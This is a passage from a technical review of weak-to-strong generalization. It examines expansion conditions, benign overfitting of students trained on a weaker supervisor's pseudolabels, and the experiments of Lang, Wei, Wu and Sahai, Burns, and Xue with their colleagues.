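The cut statistic and the overlap detector can make opposite choices about training data. The cut statistic keeps inputs whose neighbors have the same pseudolabel. If an overlap input is close to many hard-only inputs, its neighbors have nearly random labels, so the cut statistic may discard it. The overlap detector selects the same input because it is close to hard-only inputs.

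## Do the expansion conditions hold for real models and data?

The theorems on correction and coverage both require the data to expand. Expansion is a property of all possible inputs, but a researcher has only a sample. A sample of 25,000 film reviews may not contain a single pair of paraphrases, so a graph linking neighbors in the sample would have no links and zero expansion, even if every review had thousands of possible paraphrases.

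Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with BigGAN, a neural network that generates photographs. They searched through everything the generator can produce and found pairs of very similar images where a classifier got one right and the other wrong. Nearest neighbors in a fixed set of 100,000 generated images were much further apart.

Even with a complete graph, the computation would be hard. A class with only 80 correctly labeled reviews has more than 10²⁴ subsets, any of which could fail to expand. Deciding whether they all expand is coNP-complete, a result that Lang and colleagues take from *The complexity of testing whether a graph is a superconcentrator*, by Papadimitriou, Yannakakis and colleagues (1981). A single set that fails to expand is enough to disprove the condition, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that every set expands, and finding one would show that P = NP. The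 theorems require expansion only for the sets that the student's hypothesis class generates, and whether an efficient check exists for those is an open question.

### Generating the missing neighbors

Lang and colleagues get around the empty graph by producing a neighbor for each input instead of looking for one in the sample. They call the procedure a neighborhood oracle. To study correction, the oracle takes each wrongly labeled review and returns one correctly labeled neighbor. For a set U of correctly labeled reviews, the estimated expansion ĉ(U) is then

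(share of wrongly labeled reviews whose returned neighbor is in U) / (share of correctly labeled reviews in U).

Suppose the sample contains 80 correctly labeled reviews and 20 wrongly labeled ones, and U is the set where a given student predicts the true label. The theorem also requires the student to be robust on U. The student is right on 72 of the 80, or 90%. The oracle rewrites each of the 20 so that the rule labels it correctly, and the student is right on 15 of the rewritten reviews, or 75%. The estimate is 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83.

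Apart from sampling error, this estimate can only understate the expansion of U, because a wrongly labeled review counts toward expansion if any of its neighbors is in U, and the oracle tries just one. A poor oracle therefore makes the estimate more conservative.

### The sample size that the guarantee needs

The estimate for a single set is a ratio of two sample shares. Estimating c is harder because c is the smallest ratio over the whole family of sets. If the family is large, some set will have a higher ratio in the sample than in the population, and that set may be the one that determines c.

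Theorem 5.1 limits this error by the complexity of the family, measured by its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of points for which the family can pick out every possible subset. Let n_w and n_r be the numbers of wrongly and correctly labeled inputs in the sample, and m their sum. Suppose every set in the family contains at least a share q̄ of the correctly labeled inputs, and let γ = n_r·q̄/n_w. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set U in the family satisfies

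ĉ(U) − c(U) ≤ 4(4 + √γ) · √{[d·log(2em/d) + log(8/δ)] / (n_w·q̄²)},

where c(U) is the same ratio in the population. With two labels, Lang and colleagues prove that the sets of mistakes made by a hypothesis class have a VC dimension no higher than that of the class itself. (The theorems on correction and coverage use only the robust part of such sets, which this proof doesn't cover.)

The error goes to zero as the sample grows, so one could in principle use a finite sample to check whether a population expands. But this would take far more data than the experiment has. Its SentenceBERT model turns each review into 768 numbers, so a linear classifier on top of it has a VC dimension of 769. With equal samples of the two kinds, q̄ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, bringing the error down to 0.1 would take nearly 1.9 billion wrongly labeled reviews. The IMDb test set has roughly 100 wrongly labeled reviews for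 one label and 160 for the other.

A sample of that size is much more informative about one student chosen in advance. If the student is right on 80 of 100 rewritten reviews, the standard error of its accuracy is 4 percentage points.

### Searching for the worst set

Lang and colleagues replaced the search over all sets with a heuristic. In practice, only students that the training procedure can produce from some training sample matter. So they trained five students, each on a random 80% of the covered training reviews, computed the ratio for each, and kept the smallest.

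This search can only overestimate c, because the worst of five students may be much better than the worst student in the class. The five were also similar, since any two of them shared about 80% of their training data on average. The oracle tends to make c too low, and the experiment doesn't show which error is larger.

### Measuring the film rule

The experiment used the IMDb reviews and the two-word rule from the earlier examples. In the exact version, the rule counts how often "incredible" and "horrible" occur, assigns the label of the more frequent word, and abstains if they tie. The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT representations. Lang and colleagues stopped training early based on the student's agreement with the rule on the remaining 20% of covered reviews, so training used no true labels. They did not tune the learning rate or other settings.

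They defined the neighbors of a review as the texts that a pretrained paraphrase model could produce from it. To get an uncovered neighbor, they blocked the model from writing either of the two words. To get from a wrongly labeled review to a correctly labeled one, they then asked GPT-4 to rewrite a random sentence of the uncovered paraphrase using the other word. In their example, a film that was "an incredible burden" to watch becomes "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". They used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases that changed the sentiment.

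The table shows the results for covered reviews. Disagreement and student error are the highest values from the five runs.

| | Unfavorable (label 0) | Favorable (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with supervisor | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

For unfavorable reviews, the bound is less than half the supervisor's error rate, and the student did correct many of the rule's mistakes. For favorable reviews, the bound is above the supervisor's error rate, and the student's worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish the two cases.

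That reading is fair for unfavorable reviews but too strong for favorable ones. An upper bound of 37% allows any error from 0% to 37%, so it doesn't predict that correction will fail. The outcome also varied between runs. Over five runs on the favorable reviews, the student's error averaged 30.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, against 32.9% for the rule. The average gain of 2 points is well within the variation between runs.

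The same data show that expansion in one direction doesn't imply expansion in the other. The self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues uses expansion from wrongly to correctly labeled reviews, which was 0.17 for unfavorable reviews and 0.32 for favorable ones. Lang and colleagues' version of the theorem requires more than 0.12 for unfavorable reviews and more than 0.49 for favorable ones, so it doesn't apply to the favorable reviews.

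### The missing robustness term

The bounds in the table leave out the penalty that Theorem B.1 adds for inputs where the student isn't robust. Lang and colleagues say so in their appendix, where they state that their aim was to show that expansion is present. The bounds are guarantees only if every student was fully robust, which the experiment didn't measure.

For unfavorable reviews, the conclusion can tolerate a fair amount of non-robustness. Each 1% of non-robust inputs adds about 0.23 percentage points, so the bound stays below the supervisor's 11% as long as the student is non-robust on less than about a quarter of the reviews. The exact figure of 5% is less secure. In the paper's separate table of accuracies, the student's average error on these reviews is 4.5% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. At least one of those five runs must therefore have had an error above 5%. (The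 two tables can't describe the same runs on the same reviews, since a worst case of 4% would be below the average.)

The term can't be dropped in general. For the bag-of-words student, which copies the rule, the shortened formula with an expansion of 0.848 would put an upper bound of about −10% on the error, which is impossible because an error rate can't be negative.

Lang and colleagues could have estimated part of this term from the paraphrases they already had, by counting how often a student labeled a review and its paraphrase differently. A guarantee that tolerates a few inconsistent neighbors would also require robust expansion, which their procedure doesn't measure.

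The sentiment check may also have raised the measured expansion for correction. It apparently used a linear classifier on the same SentenceBERT representation as the student, with an error rate of 10.6%. Discarding the paraphrases that this classifier misjudges also removes many that the student would misjudge, so the student appears more accurate on the rest.

### Uncovered reviews

The bound for reviews without a label depends on expansion to correctly labeled reviews and to wrongly labeled ones. The student's errors are again the highest of five runs.

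| | Unfavorable (label 0) | Favorable (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labeled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labeled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on student's error | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error | 16% | 29% |

Both bounds are below the 50% error of random guessing, even though only 6% of the reviews have labels. Both kinds of expansion are also above zero, which supports using the stronger coverage theorem rather than the version that relies on correct labels alone.

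The bound for unfavorable reviews is fragile, however. An expansion of 0.16 means the student was wrong on paraphrases of correctly labeled reviews about one-sixth as often as on ordinary uncovered reviews. Reviewers who write "horrible" may express their opinion more plainly than others, and the sentiment check probably removed some of the harder paraphrases. The low expansion makes the denominator of the bound very small. If the student had disagreed with the rule on 13% of covered reviews instead of 12%, the bound would have been about 64%.

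Robustness also matters much more here. With these values, the theorem applies only if the student is non-robust on less than about 2% of uncovered unfavorable reviews. The published coefficient for the robustness term is negative because a simplification in the formula fails when the two expansion rates are this far apart. If we redo the count without that simplification, each 1% of non-robust reviews adds about 4 percentage points to the bound.

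By the same count, the bound for the favorable reviews tolerates more non-robustness. It stays better than guessing until the student is non-robust on about 11% of them.

### How far one experiment goes

Lang and colleagues describe their experiments as limited in scope, and they tested only one dataset, with one rule and one pretrained representation. Because the rule was simple, they could turn a wrongly labeled review into a correctly labeled one by changing a single word, which isn't possible when the supervisor is a neural network.

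Broadening the neighborhood never lowers ordinary expansion, but it requires more consistency from the student, so a measured c is meaningful only alongside a robustness figure for the same neighborhood. Without that figure, the experiment shows only that a natural neighborhood for text can connect many wrongly labeled inputs to correctly labeled ones, and that the connection was stronger for the label on which the student improved more.

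### Generated images

Wei and colleagues had earlier checked expansion on images, where a generator can supply the neighbors. They sampled BigGAN images from ten broad categories, such as dogs, trucks and fruit, and trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each, which reached 93.74% accuracy.

They then took 200 images from each category and adjusted the generator's input to look for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of the images they found one within a fixed distance, and the pairs looked very similar. The mislabeled set had a probability of 0.0626, and its neighborhood therefore had a probability of about 0.2. This gives an expansion factor of 3.2, just above the factor of 3 that their theorem requires.

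If this factor held for every relevant set and similar images always had the same true category, the theorem would limit the student's error to about 5.7%. Wei and colleagues trained a new classifier on the first classifier's pseudolabels for 10,000 further images per category, and penalized it for changing its prediction when an image was slightly altered. The new classifier's error was 4.31%.

The agreement is encouraging, but the check covers only one set. The theorem requires every small enough set within each category to expand, including the subsets of the mislabeled images, and a cluster of related mistakes could fail to expand even if the whole set does. Wei and colleagues don't explain why they set the distance limit at 19.765. It may be the distance that captured 20% of the images, and a smaller limit would have given a factor below 3.

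The new classifier correctly labeled 67% of the misclassified images found in this search, excluding those almost identical to their starting image. It corrected more of the images that were close to a correctly labeled neighbor than of those further away, as one would expect if correct labels override wrong ones nearby. Neither the images nor their neighbors were in its training set.

Wei and colleagues also tested how much the consistency penalty contributes by transferring classifiers from one image collection to another. The table shows percent accuracy on the new collection.

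| Transfer | Supervisor | Student, pseudolabels only | With consistency penalty | With all additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits to digits on colored backgrounds | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 93.8 |
| Plain digits to house numbers | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 46.8 |
| STL-10 photographs to CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 67.0 |

The additions in the last column make the consistency carry over better to new images and let the student ignore some of its pseudolabels. Students improved a little without the penalty or these additions, and the penalty alone made a large difference in only one of the three cases. So training for consistency can help a lot, but the benefit varies with the data. The figures come from single runs and show the best accuracy reached during training.

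### A gain that the bound missed

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, measured Lang and colleagues' expansion on a very different task, outlining cell nuclei in images of rat brains. The supervisor was the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, which has trouble with overlapping nuclei. Before training the student, the researchers filtered the supervisor's outlines with fixed rules and added artificial overlaps by pasting one nucleus over another.

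To apply a theorem about classification, they treated each outline as either right or wrong, depending mainly on how well it matched a human annotation. The supervisor was wrong on 19% of nuclei and the student on 16%, a modest correction. Unlike Lang and colleagues, they included robustness, and found the student non-robust on 15% of nuclei. With an expansion of 0.43 and a disagreement of 17%, Theorem 4.1 gave a bound of 32%.

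Bai and colleagues consider this bound reasonably close to the actual error and take it as support for the theory. But it is twice the student's error and well above the supervisor's, so it gives no reason to expect the student to improve on the supervisor. The tighter Theorem B.1 would give a bound of about 25%, and about 22% even if the student were fully robust. At this level of expansion and disagreement, the theory can't guarantee the correction that took place. This is a second reason not to treat the result for favorable film reviews as a case where the theory correctly predicted failure.

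Some of the gain may also have come from the student receiving eight image channels when the supervisor received only two, and from the added overlaps, which taught the student a skill that the supervisor lacked.

### Larger language models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure expansion on a larger language model. Shin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter student but measured only overlap density.

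The expansion conditions are hard to check, partly for practical reasons. When the supervisor is itself a language model, one would have to generate paraphrases of each mislabeled input and run the supervisor on them until it labeled one correctly. If it labeled none correctly after 100 attempts, the input might have no such neighbor, or the search might have been too short. One would also need the true label of every input and some assurance that paraphrasing had not changed it. For a mathematical proof or a long program, it is not obvious what should count as a paraphrase.

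*Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) provides the closest evidence. The supervisor was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 16 labeled examples in its prompt. The student was the same model without the examples, with a small set of added parameters trained on the supervisor's answers to 100 unlabeled questions. It did better than the supervisor on all nine tasks, by about 3 to 11 points. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the supervisor's accuracy was 75.1% and the student's was 86.0%.

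Jukić and Šnajder then examined where the student had changed the supervisor's answers on new questions, sorting the questions by their distance, in the model's internal representation, to the nearest training question with a correct pseudolabel. Corrections became rarer as this distance grew (correlation −0.968), and the student more often changed correct answers to wrong ones where no correct pseudolabel was nearby. The trend was similar for questions from other datasets (correlation −0.916). By an approximate measure, the student's outputs were also less sensitive than the supervisor's to small changes in the input.

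These results match the pattern in the generated images, at a much larger scale and with ordinary text. They don't measure c, which is how much of the wrongly labeled set a given set of correct answers reaches. Questions close to the training data may also be easier to correct for reasons unrelated to their neighbors' labels. One could test this by replacing some nearby correct pseudolabels with wrong ones and checking whether the corrections disappear.

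## Can a student fit every wrong label and still classify correctly?

A student that fits all its pseudolabels repeats the supervisor's mistakes on the training inputs, but it can still classify new inputs correctly. Suppose ten film reviews each contain one phrase that occurs nowhere else in the data. A linear student scores each review with a weighted sum of eleven features. The first feature is +1 for favorable reviews and −1 for unfavorable ones. Each of the other ten is 1 for the review that contains its phrase and 0 for all others. The supervisor labels eight reviews correctly and two wrongly.

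The student has 11 weights and 10 labels to fit, so infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly. The set with the smallest sum of squares gives the first feature a weight of 6/11, or about 0.55. In a favorable review with a correct label, the unique phrase gets a weight of 0.45, which brings the total to 1. In a favorable review that the supervisor called negative, the phrase gets a weight of −1.55, which brings the total to −1. A new review contains none of these phrases, so its score is 0.55 or −0.55, always with the correct sign.

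Fitting every training label exactly is called interpolation. When an interpolating student still predicts well, its overfitting is called benign. Here it is benign because the student fits each wrong label using a feature unique to that review. If both mislabeled reviews had shared a phrase that also occurs in new reviews, the student would have learned the mistake and repeated it. A supervisor's mistakes are systematic, so this example doesn't yet explain how a student could fit them harmlessly.

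### Where the errors go

The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is the minimum-norm interpolating solution. If X has one row of features per example and ỹ lists the labels, its weights are

f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ỹ.

Gradient descent on squared loss reaches this solution if all weights start at zero. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that, with enough features, the choice of training loss does not change the solution. For 1,000 examples and Gaussian features of equal variance, about 70,000 features are enough for the support vector machine, a standard classification method, to give the same weights.

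Real inputs don't come with private phrases, but many unimportant features can do the same job together. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for random label noise. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

(noise variance) × (k/n + n/R)

to the squared error. Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of high-variance directions in the data, and R is the effective number of remaining directions. If the remaining directions all have equal variance, R is simply how many there are. With 1,000 examples, 10 high-variance directions and a million others, the factor is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. With only 20,000 others it is 0.06. The noise does little harm if it can spread over far more low-variance directions than there are examples.

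The student must also retain the true signal, which is easier in classification than in predicting numbers. If each review in the example had 90 unique phrases instead of one, the weight on the first feature would fall to 0.06. That is almost useless as an estimate of 1, but it still has the right sign. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that in a range of settings, the minimum-norm solution's classification error goes to zero even though its squared error is little better than that of always predicting zero.

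Both analyses assume that label errors are random given the input. Wu and Sahai extended the theory to labels from a fixed supervisor.

### A supervisor with fewer and flatter features

In Wu and Sahai's model, an input is a long list of independent Gaussian features, which represent what a network learned in pretraining. The student is a linear classifier on these features. This is a reasonable approximation to fine-tuning if the network's weights barely change, and it also describes a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations.

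Three numbers describe the student's features:

- There are d = n^p features in total, with p above 1.
- A much smaller number, s = n^r, are favored and have a variance of about n^(p−q−r). The others have a variance of about 1.
- A larger q means that the favored features stand out less.

The true label is the sign of one favored feature. The supervisor has a subset of the student's features, including this one, and its own parameters p_w, q_w and r_w. Its favored features typically stand out less than the student's.

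The supervisor learns from n true labels, then labels all of m = n^u new inputs, where u is above 1. The student trains only on those m pseudolabels. Both models use the minimum-norm solution, so both fit every label they receive. Since the student has all the supervisor's features, it could also reproduce the supervisor's labels on every possible input.

### Survival and contamination

Let x* be the feature whose sign is the true label, scaled to have variance 1. On a new input, the student's score has the form

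score = SU · x* + CN · g,

where g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x*. The survival SU measures how much of the true feature remains in the student after both rounds of training. The contamination CN measures the combined effect of all the other features.

The student is right when the score has the same sign as x*. The pair (x*, g) is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, so the probability of agreement depends only on an angle:

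accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(SU/CN).

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The absolute size of the survival doesn't matter, so survival and contamination can both shrink toward zero as long as contamination shrinks faster.

### The theorem

Theorem 3.2 describes what happens as n grows. Besides the setup above, it requires

- q + r > u and q_w + r_w > 1,
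- u < [p + 1 + q + r − (q_w + r_w)] / 2, so there can't be too many pseudolabels.

Let τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r). The threshold is

u = q_w + r_w − min{1 − r, τ}.

The student's error goes to zero above this threshold and to 1/2, which is random guessing, below it. The supervisor approaches random guessing if p_w + 1 − 2(q_w + r_w) is negative.

When q + r > u, principal component analysis, which finds high-variance directions without using labels, can't recover the favored features, so the student needs the pseudolabels.

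Suppose the student has (p, q, r) = (3, 0.9, 0.5) and the supervisor has (2, 1.3, 0.4). With n = 1,000, the student has a billion features, of which about 32 are favored with a variance of about 63,000. The supervisor has a million, of which about 16 are favored with a variance of about 8. For the supervisor, 2 + 1 − 2 × 1.7 = −0.4, so it approaches random guessing. For the student, τ = 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 and 1 − r = 0.5, which puts the threshold at

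u = 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2.

The allowed range ends at q + r = 1.4, because the other upper limit, 1.85, is higher. According to the theorem, the student succeeds with between n^1.2 and n^1.4 pseudolabels, or roughly 4,000 to 16,000 when n is 1,000.

The same thresholds apply when each input has several yes-or-no labels, because this amounts to several separate classification problems.

### How labels near chance can add up

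A supervisor that is right 53% of the time still gives information about the true feature, and a student can combine that information across many labels. At 53% accuracy, the correlation ρ between the supervisor's score and x* is about 0.1. The student can score each feature by multiplying its standardized value by the pseudolabel and summing over all m inputs. The true feature's total is about 0.8ρm, while an irrelevant feature's total is random, with a typical size of √m. With 10,000 pseudolabels, the true feature's total is about 800 and an irrelevant feature's typical size is 100.

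In the theorem's range, the minimum-norm solution is close to a simple rule: each standardized feature counts in proportion to its total times its variance. If v is the variance of the favored features, this gives

SU/CN ≈ 0.8ρ√m / √(s + d/v²).

The s under the root comes from the other favored features, and d/v² comes from the unfavored ones. The ratio grows with the number of pseudolabels, and a large v keeps the unfavored features from obscuring the signal.

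This also explains why the student doesn't copy the supervisor's systematic errors. Most of those errors come from small weights that the supervisor places on a huge number of unfavored features. In the student's representation, each of these features has a variance of about 1, while the true feature has a higher variance, v. A minimum-norm student relies more on the true feature because a small weight there changes the score a lot. It still fits the wrong labels in its training data by spreading tiny weights over a billion features, but their contributions mostly cancel on a new input.

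The approximation gives the following accuracies for the worked case.

| True labels (n) | Supervisor | Student, n^1.1 pseudolabels | Student, n^1.3 pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 78% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 52% | 88% | 97% |

As n grows, the supervisor gets worse because its number of features grows much faster than its number of true labels. The student still gets better because the growing number of pseudolabels more than makes up for their lower quality.

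With enough pseudolabels, a student can even do better than it would with the supervisor's true labels. Wu and Sahai note that, in some settings, the student would perform near chance if trained on the n true labels but approaches perfect accuracy when trained on the m pseudolabels.

These large gains in accuracy are consistent with proofs elsewhere that a student's squared loss can't fall below roughly the square of its supervisor's. Here the student's scores shrink toward zero, so its squared loss stays close to its starting value.

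### The published threshold is sometimes too high

In the table, the column for n^1.1 pseudolabels doesn't fit the theorem. Since 1.1 is below the threshold of 1.2, the student's accuracy should fall toward 50% as n grows, but the estimate rises from 78% to 88%.

The difference comes from a step in Wu and Sahai's proof that uses only the supervisor's weights. A supervisor's label depends on each weight multiplied by the size of its feature, so a weight on a high-variance feature has more influence. In the worked case, leaving out feature size makes the correlation ρ shrink like n^−0.35. But ρ has to shrink at the same rate as the ratio of survival to contamination that determines the supervisor's accuracy, which shrinks only like n^−0.2.

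Correcting this replaces q_w + r_w in the threshold with 2(q_w + r_w) − p_w, which is never larger. In the worked case, the threshold falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so the student succeeds over the whole range from 1 to 1.4. The student still succeeds in every case the theorem classifies as a success, and also in some cases it classifies as failures.

The student still fails in some settings. One example is a student with parameters (2, 0.9, 0.5) and a supervisor with (1.4, 0.9, 0.5). The supervisor's features all have the same variance, so the correction changes nothing and both formulas give a threshold of 1.2. The allowed range again ends at 1.4. The student's favored features have a variance of only n^0.6, compared with n^1.6 before. With fewer than n^1.2 pseudolabels, the unfavored features overwhelm the signal and the student's accuracy approaches 50%.

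### A student with the same features

Wu and Sahai conclude that a model can't improve by learning from its own pseudolabels. Their theorem allows success for some u only if p + 1 > (q + r) + (q_w + r_w). If student and supervisor have the same features, this becomes p + 1 > 2(q + r), which is the condition for the supervisor to do well by itself. A supervisor near chance therefore couldn't help a student with the same features.

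If all the shared features have equal variance, the student does not emphasize the true feature over the directions that contain the supervisor's errors. It learns a noisy copy of the supervisor, and more pseudolabels only make the copy closer. The gains in the worked case are large because the true feature stands out far more in the student's features than in the supervisor's.

But the conclusion is too strong when the features both models share already favor the true one. If both have (2, 1.1, 0.5), the supervisor is near chance, but by the corrected threshold the student approaches perfect accuracy for u between 1.4 and 1.6. The second round of training applies the same emphasis again, to labels that already lean slightly toward the true feature. This agrees with earlier work that Wu and Sahai cite, in which a model trained on its own outputs relies more on its highest-variance directions.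 It also agrees with Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, where a student surpasses a supervisor with the same hypothesis class and training rule.

### Simulations with 50 true labels

Wu and Sahai tested the theory on simulated data. They trained eight supervisors, each on n = 50 true labels, and 16 students per supervisor. The number of pseudolabels ranged from 50 to about 160, and each test used 100 new inputs. Each supervisor had 239 features of practically equal variance, so the correction to the threshold doesn't affect these tests.

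They compared two kinds of student, one that the theory predicts will succeed and one that it predicts will fail. The first had 2,500 features, including 10 favored ones with about 26 times the variance of the rest. The second had 353 features, including 22 favored ones with only about 1.6 times the variance of the rest.

The supervisor's accuracy was close to chance, and the students' accuracy rose with the number of pseudolabels. Wu and Sahai report that the theory correctly predicted which student would succeed. However, the students' accuracy did not jump sharply from chance to near-perfect, and students trained on the same number of true labels always did better.

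The simulations are also a weak test of a theorem about large n. For the first student, the predicted range of success runs from u = 1 to u = 1.2. The simulations used five values of u from 1 to 1.3, and only two of them lie strictly between 1 and 1.2.

With 50 to 160 pseudolabels, a simpler student that averaged the training examples of each label was significantly more accurate than the interpolating one. This averaging approximates the first few steps of gradient descent. So stopping early was better at this scale, although fitting every wrong label can be harmless for very large n.

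### How much depends on the model

The theorem describes a limit, and the student may approach it slowly. In the worked case, the student's error is still about 3% with a million true labels and 63 million pseudolabels. A real student has a fixed number of labels, so how fast the error falls matters as much as the limit.

Wu and Sahai also assume that the true label depends on a single favored feature, and they argue that near-perfect accuracy requires this. In real data, they expect the student to move between two intermediate error rates instead. The single-feature requirement seems stricter than necessary. As Muthukumar and colleagues point out, rotating the axes doesn't change the minimum-norm solution, and the favored features all have the same variance. Any direction made up entirely of favored features can therefore serve as the single feature.

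The main restriction is that the true direction must lie within the features that both models favor. If a tenth of its squared length lay on unfavored features, the student would learn almost nothing about that part, so the ratio of survival to contamination couldn't exceed √0.9/√0.1 = 3, and accuracy would level off at about 90%. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) also finds that the alignment between the target and the data's high-variance direction helps determine whether overfitting is harmless.

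Wu and Sahai also simplify by assuming Gaussian features, but they expect their results to extend to other distributions without heavy tails. Some caution is reasonable because *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can behave very differently when the student minimizes another measure of weight size, such as the sum of absolute weights.

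The assumption of two levels of variance may matter most. A real network's features probably have many levels, and some of the supervisor's errors could fall on features that the student also emphasizes. Wu and Sahai expect a third phase in that case. If the supervisor relies mainly on a misleading direction that has low variance in its own features but intermediate variance in the student's, then with enough pseudolabels the student would learn that direction too and begin to imitate the supervisor. Wu and Sahai also expect imitation once the pseudolabels far outnumber the student's features, because no spare features would remain to absorb the errors. They haven't proved either prediction.

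## When does fitting the supervisor's errors do harm?

Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy on true labels throughout training on pseudolabels. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually rose until the end. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the first pass through the training data was complete.

To measure how much fitting the supervisor's errors hurt the student, the researchers compared the final student with the best checkpoint from its training. On language tasks, the best checkpoint had recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap. Choosing that checkpoint requires true labels, so the researchers called it "cheating". Stopping when the student agreed most with the pseudolabels gained only about 5 points. On reward modeling, the best checkpoint was about 5 points ahead of the final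 student. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

Burns and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, but none helped. These were stronger weight decay (an L2 penalty), dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and LoRA, which restricts how far fine-tuning can change each layer. They also penalized students for changing their answers when an input was rephrased. The expansion theorems suggest that this penalty should help, but it brought no improvement on the few tasks they tried. The confidence loss did reduce the overfitting.

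The damage also seems to be partly superficial. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's activations and 78% using its activations after fine-tuning on pseudolabels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. So training on flawed labels made the true answer easier to recover from the activations, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's.

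*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports significant overfitting in three later series of language models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its error bounds that students should avoid excessive training. This advice is too simple as a general rule, because Wu and Sahai's student models could approach perfect accuracy even though they fit every wrong label.

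### Errors that the student's features can express

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function of fixed features. It divides each model's features into a principal part, which a training sample estimates reliably, and a remainder that has little effect on new inputs. As in Wu and Sahai's model, the remainder can still let a student fit every training label.

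Let y be the list of true values for the student's n training inputs. The matrix P_w keeps the part of y that the supervisor's principal features can express, and P_s does the same for the student. (Both also shrink what they keep, depending on regularization.) The theorem compares the student with the same model trained on true labels. The average squared difference between their predictions is approximately

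‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n.

Here (I − P_w)y is what the supervisor fails to learn, and P_s picks out the part of it that the student's principal features can express. The student repeats only that part of the supervisor's error, no matter how closely it fits the pseudolabels.

In the paper's example, the true value y has mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's one principal feature mixes y with an unrelated variable ζ, also of variance 1:

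√0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ.

The best prediction from this feature is 0.6y + √0.24 · ζ. It misses y by 0.4y − √0.24 · ζ, so the supervisor's average squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4.

The student's principal feature is y itself, and its other features are a very large number of weak noise variables. The student fits the supervisor's predictions almost exactly on the training inputs, using the noise features to reproduce the ζ part. On a new input, those features contribute almost nothing and the student predicts 0.6y, so its error is 0.4² = 0.16. If the true value is 2, the supervisor's predictions scatter around 1.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.49, while the student predicts 1.2 every time.

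The remaining error is pure shrinkage, which would not matter if the task were to predict the sign of y. The supervisor predicts the sign correctly about 78% of the time, and the student does so nearly always.

In the example, the same fitting would be harmful if ζ were a second principal feature of the student. The student could then express the supervisor's whole error and would inherit all 0.4 of it, though it would still be nearly perfect if trained on true labels. Richer features can therefore make a student worse at learning from a particular supervisor if they can represent that supervisor's errors.

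Li and Cai prove an exact formula for the error of a student that keeps precisely the part of the labels its features can express. The student's error equals the error it would have if trained on true labels, plus the average square of the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express.

### How well the overlap predicts results

The formula contains the true values, but the matrix P_s(I − P_w) does not. Xue and colleagues therefore measured the most that this matrix can stretch any list of labels, and checked whether a larger value went with a higher student error. They fixed the student and varied the supervisor in three sets of tests:

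- MolBERT, a model of molecules, learned to predict three physical properties from 150 small transformers.
- A text-embedding model learned two tasks about moral judgment from 22 others, with only a linear classifier trained on top.
- Qwen-7B learned three language tasks from 28 smaller language models, with all its weights trained.

The rank correlation between the measure and the student's error was strong throughout. The third set is the hardest test of the theory, which assumes that features stay fixed, because full fine-tuning changes them. For each task in this set, Xue and colleagues tried 98 settings for computing the measure and reported the best result. Choosing the best setting requires knowing the students' errors, but even the worst settings gave a correlation of around 0.6.

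The measure ranks supervisors for a given student but doesn't predict whether the student will surpass any of them. Supervisors with better features also tend to be more accurate, so some of the correlation may reflect better labels. Xue and colleagues compared their measure with the size of the supervisor's representation, which was a poor predictor among the smaller language models. The supervisor's own error would have been a stronger baseline, although measuring it requires true labels.

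### Scarce and abundant pseudolabels

Xue and colleagues assume fixed features and do not consider the length of training. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun, studies a student that learns its features by gradient descent. Each input has three patches, like pieces of an image. Two contain signals and the third contains random noise. An easy signal always looks the same within a class, while a hard signal ν can appear as ν or −ν. As in the overlap model, inputs contain only easy signals, only hard signals or both, in proportions p_e, p_h and p_b.

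The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies one linear filter to every patch and sums the results. Its responses to ν and −ν cancel, so it does no better than chance on hard-only inputs, and its overall error is about p_h/2. The student has two layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative values. One of its filters can respond to ν and another to −ν, so it can classify every input correctly.

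When pseudolabels are scarce, the student fits them mainly by memorizing the noise patches. What happens on new inputs depends on

S = n · p_b² · ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d),

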